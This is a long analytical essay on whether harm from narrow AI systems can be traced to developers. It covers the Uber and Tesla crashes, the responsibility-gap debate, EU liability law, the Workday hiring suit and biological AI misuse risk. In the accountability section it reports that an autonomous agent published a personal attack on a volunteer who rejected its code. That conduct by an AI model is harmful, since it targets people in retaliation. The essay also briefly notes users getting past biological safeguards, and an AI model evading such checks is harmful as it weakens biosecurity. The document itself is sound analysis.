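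If one in 50 of 20 million teenagers suffered harm worth $250,000, the total for those 400,000 teenagers would be $100 billion. The $17 billion settlement is far smaller, and it was never meant to measure that harm. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta told the court it might face penalties of $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely or impossible. Meta had good reason to settle regardless of the scientific evidence, and it will pay billions of dollars before anyone has established whether the number of teenagers harmed this much is 400,000 or 4,000.

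## Can harm be traced to the developer? Driving systems and liability law

Jurors in Los Angeles had to consider years of a young woman's life to decide how far Meta and YouTube had contributed to her depression. A car crash is much easier to investigate. It happens at a definite time and place, and a car with driving software usually records its speed, its steering and some of what its sensors detected. If harm from any narrow system can be traced to its developer, harm from driving software should be.

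### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

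| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
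| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the record of where that object had been. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as she walked across the road, so it could not predict her path.

When the system finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have provided a backup.

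Zwetsloot and Dafoe's short account of this crash, which centres on the disabled emergency brake, is therefore incomplete. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 50 metres away when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on braking. When the software predicted the collision, the car was about 22 metres away. Only braking as hard as the road surface allowed, which would have stopped the car in about 21 metres, might still have saved her. The poor predictions and the restricted brakes both contributed to her death, and fixing either might have prevented it.

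Vasquez was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and failure to deal with "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings of what drivers were doing. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

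Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

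Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide how much of the death was Uber's fault.

### Key Largo, Florida, 2019

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home with Autopilot on. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph, then dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

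The car's data again gave a detailed account of the crash. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) records that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian. It gave no audible warning of any of them and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert.

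Tesla also had records of how McGee used the system. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for not paying attention. He often cleared them by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The owner's manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, including on the two-lane country road where McGee crashed. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla did not respond.

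In August 2025 a jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. The jurors valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. They also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

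Tesla appealed, and in July several outside groups filed briefs supporting it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million.

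Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. NetChoice, a technology trade association, joined a brief arguing that the jury judged a 2019 car by today's standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, so the courts have not settled whether Tesla must pay, more than seven years after the crash.

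### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. People usually hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could have known what it would do and could have controlled it. A programmer who writes every rule meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, until neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept harms for which it would be unfair to blame anyone.

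The two crashes are poor examples of this gap because both involved design choices that people made. Regardless of what Uber's software had learned about recognising objects, people decided that it would ignore an object's history after each new label, and they added the one-second pause. Tesla's staff chose how easily a driver could clear a strikeout. Matthias's argument applies better to a system whose dangerous behaviour its makers never chose and could not have found by testing.

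The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of assigning responsibility for a harm when many people contributed to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in government in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to software. If ten people each make a small mistake and the combination kills somebody, each can truthfully say that the death would not have happened without the other nine. The NTSB's list for Tempe includes a driver, a company, a pedestrian and a state. Even so, the crash would not fall under Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility", because one company built the system and ran the tests.

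Sometimes most of the blame for a failure falls on one of the many people involved, a human operator who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Vasquez was only partly a crumple zone. Prosecutors charged only her, although Uber had designed the system, removed her colleague and failed to check on her. But she shared the blame, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job. The case for calling her a crumple zone rests on the NTSB's finding that long periods of distraction are a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber relied on one person as its main safeguard and gave her a dull job that people are known to do badly.

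Other writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people design, build, own and operate these machines, and so remain responsible for them. On this view, a company that can't predict what its product will do is still responsible for deciding to sell it. The philosopher Daniel Tigard adds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that we can hold someone responsible by demanding an explanation or expecting better behaviour in future, as well as by blaming them. He thinks these practices are flexible enough to cope with learning machines.

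This reply works well against the claim that nobody can be held accountable for the harm, but less well against the claim that nobody deserves blame for it. Suppose a company tests a learning system as thoroughly as anyone could ask, and the system later kills a person in a way no expert foresaw. It seems fair to make the company explain what happened, repair the system and compensate the family, because it chose to sell the product and earned money from it. It would be much harsher to call the company reckless, so a company can owe compensation even when nobody deserves blame.

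### Conditions in which nobody can answer

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) defend a stronger form of the worry. They argue that some failures of accountability cannot be fixed without changing how the people, systems and institutions involved are arranged. Most research, by contrast, treats such failures as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

The researchers began with 15 academic papers and sorted the relevant passages by the condition each described. They then analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, of whom 13 were technical specialists and the rest were lawyers or people who study the social aspects of AI. From these sources they identified 20 conditions in nine categories. The table applies the categories to the Tempe crash, which the paper does not discuss.

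| Category | Meaning | Did it apply in Tempe? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility is spread over many people or firms | Partly |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the actor | No: people could sue Uber and prosecute Vasquez |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or developers don't know them | Yes: there were no federal safety standards for such systems |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain or trace the system's output | Mostly no: the car recorded each classification |
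| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand blame | Only if the actor is the car |
| Temporal rationalisation | The system is too fast for oversight, or oversight decays over time | Yes: the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact |
| Accountability displacement | Blame moves to someone else | Arguably, to Vasquez |
| Ideological rationalisation | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond control | No sign of it in the crash report |
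| Economic-driven prioritisation | Profit or speed comes before accountability | Probably: Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe pressure to keep up with rivals |

At least half of the categories applied to some degree, yet investigators explained the crash in detail and Uber paid the family. Finding several of these conditions therefore suggests that accountability may fail but doesn't prove that it will. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by placing the conditions on a scale, from those that existing measures can fix to those that nothing can.

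Most of the conditions that can't be fixed concern the machine, which can't feel remorse or go to prison. This matters much less if people can hold a human or a company accountable instead. One interviewee made the same point with the example of a dog bite, for which you sue the owner.

Harm was harder to trace in the paper's own test case, which involved OpenClaw, an open-source, general-purpose agent that people can run on their own computers. One copy submitted code to a popular software library, and when a volunteer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. For more than a week, nobody could identify who was running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions in this case, but they acknowledge that choosing such an autonomous system may partly explain the result. They suggest also testing the framework on credit scoring and medical devices.

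Narrow systems usually come from an identifiable company, so they should do better on most of these questions. But a narrow tool that anyone can download and run anonymously would raise much the same difficulty as OpenClaw. Where the machine is the only identifiable actor, Nguyen and colleagues suggest restricting its use or making some person liable regardless of fault.

### From an injury to a bill

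The law already holds companies liable for some defective products even when they were not at fault. Under American law, an injured person can sue a developer in two main ways, and both require proof that the developer's conduct or product caused the injury.

In a *negligence* claim, the victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and took less care than a reasonable company would have. The evidence against Uber would have suited such a claim, since the NTSB had criticised its risk assessment and supervision. But federal law bars the use of the agency's crash reports in lawsuits over damages, so a family that goes to court has to prove the cause again with its own experts.

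A *product defect* claim is about the product, and under strict liability it can succeed even if the company was careful. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design, such as one badly welded axle, while a design defect affects every copy. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Design and warnings matter most for software, because copies of a program are normally identical.

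The claims against Tesla that reached the jury were about design and warnings. The parties disputed, among other things, what an ordinary buyer would expect Autopilot to do about a vehicle parked sideways beyond the end of the road at night. Tesla argued that its design met 2019 standards, which left the driver to decide when to use the system, and that the law did not require it to make a product nobody could misuse.

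Causation was harder to decide because it depended on what the jury compared the crash with. The victims' experts conceded that people reach for phones in every kind of car, that drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign at that junction, and that McGee might have crashed anyway. These concessions make the case against Tesla weak if the comparison is with a car that has no Autopilot.

The case for tracing the crash to Tesla is much stronger if the alternative is a better Autopilot. Alan Moore, one of the experts, testified that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash or greatly reduce its force. He also said that locking drivers out for a week after three strikeouts would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that McGee was the sole cause. He had overridden part of the system by pressing the accelerator,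 and about a minute before the crash the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

The victims' lawyers answered that a driver's carelessness does not free a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer could have foreseen it. Courts apply the same foreseeability test to deliberate misuse. Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts, so it would have had difficulty arguing that McGee's inattention was unforeseeable.

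*Shared fault* rules then determine how much each party pays. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the victims could seek about $43 million of their $129 million from Tesla. The other $86 million was McGee's share, and very few drivers have that much money or insurance. On the same findings, some other states would let the victims collect the full $129 million from Tesla, which could then try to recover McGee's share from him.

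### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes several of these steps easier for victims. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

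Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

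Another person's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the Florida crash had happened in Europe under these rules and the victims had proved a defect, they could have claimed all their compensation from Tesla. They would probably have received far less than $243 million, because European courts award smaller sums and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

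The directive also addresses the problem Matthias raised. Its preamble says that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm this causes. But unless a country's law removes the defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers of learning systems are likely to rely on that defence, and courts will have to decide how to reconcile it with the preamble.

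The directive's larger limitation is that it compensates people only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough for a claim. A European family whose benefits stopped because of a bad fraud score would have to use other laws.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of those people. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output in ordinary negligence claims, including claims by job applicants who had suffered discrimination. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. National laws on negligence and discrimination still apply, but they differ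 between countries and were mostly written for human decisions.

### When the developer sells to somebody else

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday and was rejected for all of them. Workday sells programs for managing staff and screening applicants. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated against him because he is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression.

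American employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday argued that it was only their supplier. In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed Mobley to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply the employers' instructions, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others, as employers traditionally do themselves. The judge distinguished this from supplying a simple tool such as a spreadsheet.

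If other courts follow this reasoning, a software vendor could not avoid discrimination law just by leaving the final decision to its customer. Victims could also sue the vendor instead of hundreds of its customers. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its customers' systems rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers, though many would have come from younger people or repeat applicants.

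These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. Proving discrimination will probably depend on statistics, because a single rejection has many possible explanations. The applicant may have lacked a qualification, the employer may have set a strict filter, or the software may have learned a bias from past hiring. Employers can also configure the product differently, so it might discriminate at some companies but not others.

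### Finding, proving and paying

Uber, Tesla and Workday were easy to identify. This supports the weakest version of the attribution claim, but only for products that a company sells or operates under its own name.

Proving what caused a harm depends on records, which are unusually good for driving systems. Investigators in Tempe could establish how the software had classified Herzberg at each point in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Mobley had only a rejection email and the time it arrived. He could not see his score, if he had one, or find out how the software had treated an equally qualified younger applicant. The evidence was weaker still for the German petrol stations, because researchers had to infer which of them used pricing software.

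Even a good crash recording is useful only to people who can get it. Tesla told the victims' lawyers in Florida that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, as Electrek reports. If nobody had recovered it, the jury might have reached a different verdict. Disclosure rules like the EU's are therefore likely to matter as much as the definition of a defect.

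Whether a developer pays depends on decisions that have little to do with how the harm happened. Uber paid without a trial. Tesla may have to pay $243 million, a smaller sum or nothing, depending on how the appeals court rules on foreseeability and punitive damages. In Europe, a family could prove that a fraud-scoring program ruined them financially and still have no product liability claim against its developer, because product liability law there doesn't cover purely financial losses.

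## Do specialised biology models make mass-casualty attacks easier?

If misuse of a narrow system ever causes large-scale harm, biology is one of the most likely fields for it. A contagious disease can kill millions of people because it keeps spreading without further action by the person who released it. Covid-19 has killed more than seven million people by official counts. Trading programs, benefit systems and driving software have caused nowhere near a million deaths.

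No publicly known attack has used a biological AI model. The evidence is therefore about what these models can do and how much more work it would take to turn a design into an outbreak.

### What the models do

Biological AI models learn from data about living things in roughly the way chatbots learn from text. Biologists write proteins and genomes as long strings of letters, so a model can learn from millions of examples which arrangements are likely to work. These models can, for example, predict the shapes of proteins, design new proteins, and estimate whether a drug will bind to its target.

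Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research group that tracks AI development, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including a few general-purpose ones. Nearly half design or analyse proteins or small drug-like molecules. Universities produce most of the published models, and most are small. Even the largest biology-specific training runs used about a hundredth as much computation as training a leading chatbot.

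A protein model takes in a sequence or a target and returns a sequence or a score. It has no information about who is using it or why, so it can't refuse requests for help with a weapon, as developers can train a chatbot to do. A scientist studying how a virus might escape today's vaccines, in order to design better ones, could enter exactly the same data as someone who wanted the virus to escape them.

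In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) argues that safety methods built for language models, such as content filters and refusals, don't suit specialised biological tools. The usual ways of controlling powerful AI, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, may not work either, because many biological tools need only modest computing power and public data.

### Forty thousand toxic molecules

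The best-known demonstration of misuse began when the organisers of an arms-control meeting in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company, to speak about how people might misuse AI in drug discovery. The company's staff had spent decades using computers to improve health and wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

A drug-discovery company set its software to look for toxic molecules, which it normally tries to avoid. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software generated 40,000 within hours. They included a known nerve agent and some new molecules that appeared to be even more toxic. The company made none of them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) presented the result as a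 warning to the field.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a developer's stated purpose. The company had built its tool to find medicines, and it took less than a day to make it find toxic molecules instead. The experiment is weaker evidence that such tools make mass-casualty attacks easier, because the toxicity figures were predictions, and a molecule predicted to be deadly may be unstable or extremely hard to make.

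Poisons are also not contagious. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, concluded that AI tools could already design toxins but that the resulting threat would probably be local. The 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway supports this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult responsible, had money and trained chemists, but the attack killed 14 people. The cult already knew which chemical it wanted, so a list of 40,000 other toxic chemicals would not have helped.

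### What the National Academies thought AI could not do

The committee considered two tasks that would be far more dangerous than designing a toxin. The table gives its conclusions about all three as of March 2025.

| Task | What AI tools could do | Possible scale of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin | Already possible | Local |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps model a few specific features | Epidemic or pandemic |
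| Design a new virus | Beyond any available tool | Epidemic or pandemic |

Lack of data was a large part of the explanation. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because biologists had spent decades putting their results in one public, standardised database. The committee knew of no comparable collection that could teach a model to design a virus. The harm a virus does also depends on networks of interactions inside the body, which are much harder to model than the shape of one protein.

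The committee also distinguished between designing something and making it. Biological engineers design a change, build it, test it, learn from the result and repeat. AI helps most with generating ideas and designing. Somebody still has to produce the organism in a laboratory and test whether it does what the model predicted, and the committee called physical production a significant bottleneck. This corresponds to the case in the calculation with four equally hard steps where a tool improves only one step. Automated laboratories might eventually make building and testing easier too.

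The committee's conclusions could soon be out of date, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which developments should prompt it to reassess the risks. One proposed trigger was a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate.

### Viruses designed by AI

Six months later, researchers at Stanford University and the Broad Institute posted a paper describing viruses designed by AI. The journal *Science* published the paper in August 2026. The viruses are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect only bacteria. The team used a well-studied phage as a model to produce 16 new ones that worked, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Some combinations killed bacteria that had evolved resistance to natural phages of the same type. Doctors hope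 to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

The new phages are harmless to people. Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* reports that the phages infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known phages, and that the model that designed them was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals.

The original phage has about 5,400 letters in its genome, so a new phage that is 90% similar to its nearest relative could still differ from it at several hundred of them. Because a single wrong letter can stop a virus from working, the model must have learned a good deal about which changes work together.

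The model generated thousands of genomes, and the researchers tested about 300. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the phage researcher Simon Jackson notes that only about 5% of the designs worked. Half of those had picked up mutations, so evolution probably helped make them work. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist, thinks the study raises less of a safety concern than ordinary chatbots do, because scientists had to test the designs one by one in a laboratory and few succeeded.

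The need to test designs is more reassuring than their low success rate. If 5% of designs work, a laboratory that tests 50 of them has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works. The study was practical because its test was quick and safe. The researchers only had to check whether the phages killed harmless bacteria in a dish. There is no comparably quick and safe test of whether a virus would spread from person to person.

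The phage result therefore overturns one of the National Academies' conclusions, but not the more important one. An AI model can now design a complete working virus, at least if the virus is small, well understood and closely related to natural ones. Whether this meets the committee's trigger depends on whether a 5% success rate counts as "predictably". Nobody has shown that a model can design a virus that would cause a pandemic, and the gaps in data and biological knowledge that the committee described still apply to that task.

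Some scientists were still worried. Simon Clarke, a microbiologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, praised the researchers' restraint but pointed out that other scientists might not be so careful. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University argued in a commentary accompanying the study that nobody should train models to generate the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. The researchers' precautions were largely voluntary, so at present such a rule would depend on every laboratory choosing to follow it.

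### Thirteen red tools and very few safeguards

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify the most concerning tools. Their Global Risk Index started from 1,131 tools and examined 57 of the most advanced. Each tool's score depended partly on which of its capabilities an attacker might want and on how mature and available it was.

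RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 57 tools. It rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that they need a closer look case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools were open source, according to Zakaria, and most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

A red rating is a recommendation to act. It doesn't mean anyone could make a weapon with the tool, and the index did not test what happens when somebody tries. The finding that so many tools were new may matter more than the number 13, because an index published once will soon be out of date. RAND is now building a version it can update continuously.

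The index is often cited alongside the claim that only 3% of biological AI tools have any safeguards. That figure seems to come from *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), which found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards such as filtered training data, refusals or limits on who could use them.

Epoch AI's newer survey found safeguards in 3.2% of 1,196 models. The share was 95% among the leading general-purpose language models in the survey, but 1.4%, or fewer than 20 models, among the rest.

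Many biological models have no obvious use to an attacker and need no safeguards, so these percentages don't mean that 98.6% of them are dangerous. The percentages may also overstate protection, because Epoch AI did not check whether the safeguards it counted were effective, and it warns that some are easy to remove. The share of risky models with good safeguards would be far more useful, but outsiders can't calculate it because the survey's public database understandably leaves out which models have safeguards.

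The field is also so small that its main sources are not independent of one another. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, paid for both surveys. The newer survey adapted its categories from the Global Risk Index, whose first author now works for Sentinel Bio. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

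Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report published in August, says that AI in biology is advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (quoted in Owens 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). This could mean that most of the dangerous thresholds remain uncrossed, or that the most dangerous ones do. Both readings fit the evidence from the phage study. Guerra was judging the situation in 2026 and expects it to change.

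### When a general agent operates a narrow tool

Until recently, many of these tools were too hard for beginners to use. A user may have to choose among hundreds of programs, type commands instead of clicking buttons, format the data correctly and interpret a technical result. This difficulty was an unintended safeguard, like the staff costs that limited false accusations of fraud in Michigan, and automation can remove both.

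*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on which biological tool to use for a given job. Many scored about 80% when the question just described a function, such as designing a protein. All seven did worse when the same kind of question was part of a realistic research project.

Lee and colleagues then had AI agents operate two specialised tools on simple practice tasks. The agents could complete the tasks, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working alone. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. The researchers conclude that agents may make the tools accessible to non-experts, and that the question deserves more testing. They studied only the early stages of using a tool, so the results don't show that an agent could guide a beginner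 to a dangerous design, let alone a finished weapon.

They also found that the leading commercial models often refused potentially dangerous tasks, or a filter stopped them, while the specialised tools had no such safeguards. This complicates the usual view that narrow systems are safer. When a general-purpose agent runs a specialised tool, it can provide skill that the user lacks, but it can also block dangerous requests. The risk from combining them will depend heavily on whether the agent's safeguards hold.

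The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI agents could make biological tools more dangerous without any advance in biology, by letting more people do what experts already do. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers this the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design a longer-term one.

General-purpose models are also becoming better at biological design. According to Owens, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic has not made these abilities generally available in its most capable model, and acknowledged that without strong safety measures they could help someone develop a weapon.

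Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience predicts in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that within a few years biologists will routinely put their questions to an agent, which will use a set of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. If he is right, evaluators will learn little about a tool's risk by testing it alone, because a tool that is nearly useless to a beginner one year could be easy to use the next, even if nobody changes it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of possible safeguards, recommends protecting the whole system as well as the model inside it when an agent is connected to databases, software or laboratory equipment.

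This also affects what would count as evidence against the size claim. If an attacker caused an epidemic using both a general-purpose agent and a protein model, people could reasonably disagree about whether the protein model, a narrow system, had caused large-scale harm or was only one of the tools used.

### Controlling the data

Since a biological model cannot refuse a request, most proposals try to control something else. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the data that models learn from and proposes five levels of data about pathogens. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the natural versions.

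Approved scientists could still use the restricted data. For the most sensitive data, they would send their programs to a secure computer that holds it, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Researchers in England already analyse patients' medical records in a similar way. During a serious outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible, because sharing it quickly saves lives.

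There is some evidence that withholding data would work. When the developers of two well-known biological models left out data on certain viruses, the models performed noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses. But one developer leaving out data achieves little if everyone else can still get it, so Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access at the source. They add that good controls on data could make it safer to publish models openly, so the proposal might leave many scientists with more freedom than the alternatives would.

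The proposal to restrict data on dangerous viruses has two large gaps. It applies only to newly created data, so it can't withdraw what is already public. It also assumes that a model needs data on dangerous viruses to learn about them, but Allison Berke, one of the proposal's lead authors, told Pappas that researchers can't yet say whether a model could work out the features of a particular dangerous virus from general data about viruses. If it could, restricting a narrow set of data would protect much less than supporters hope, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the proposal.

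### Controlling the models

*Managed access* means basing access to a model on how risky the model is and who the user is. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out a framework for this in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. The framework consists of levels of risk, matching levels of access, and ways to check that users are legitimate. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also watch for suspicious use and withdraw access later.

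Few developers manage access this way. Epoch AI found that only 3.8% of the models were available solely through an online interface that lets the developer control access. About 58% came with the code needed to run them. About 23% came with their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so the field is slightly less open than people sometimes suggest. Managed access cannot restrict copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

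Checking users is also difficult. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people had got past its biological safeguards, including restrictions on where they could use its models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), these people were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant any harm. Rules strict enough to keep out every attacker will probably frustrate many honest researchers, particularly those in poorer countries or at little-known institutions. A university laboratory that publishes one model is unlikely to employ anyone to vet applicants.

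Another safeguard applies at the point where a design becomes physical, when companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers.

The United States briefly required some developers to report biological models to the government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the general reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, but lowered it to 10^23, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A supercomputer that would take almost four months to reach the EU's threshold for general-purpose models could reach the order's biological threshold in about 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

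It was sensible to set a lower threshold for biological models, since even a small one could pose a serious risk, but the threshold would still have missed most biological models. Epoch AI has estimates for only a small share of them, ranging from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and only those near the top would have qualified. Halstead doubts that computation is a good guide to the risk from biological tools at all. Epoch AI's finding that progress in the field depends more on good data than on computing power supports his view.

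The National Academies' if-then strategy avoids this weakness because its triggers are new data and new abilities rather than a count of operations. However, it requires more work, because a developer can calculate how much computation it used, while experts have to judge whether a model can do something dangerous. They may disagree, as the phage study shows. Governments also have to act when a trigger is met, and Pappas reports Berke's impression that American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

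No single measure would be enough. The RAND report described by Owens recommends nine, including restrictions on materials, detection of suspicious activity and better public health systems, which might deter an attacker by making success less likely. The same models can help defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, and the strongest objection to restrictions is that they would slow that work. The proposal to restrict only a narrow band of data is less open to this objection than a rule covering every biological model.

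### Who answers for an open model?

Suppose a university laboratory publishes a protein model for designing medicines. Researchers elsewhere adapt it to a new task and publish their version. A stranger downloads that version, uses it to help design a toxin, and poisons people.

Investigators could easily find out who built the model if they knew which model to look for, because scientific papers name their authors. But the stranger ran a private copy, so neither laboratory would have any record of what he did with it, and investigators might not be able to tell from the toxin which program had helped design it, or whether any had. Even the weakest version of the attribution claim could therefore fail.

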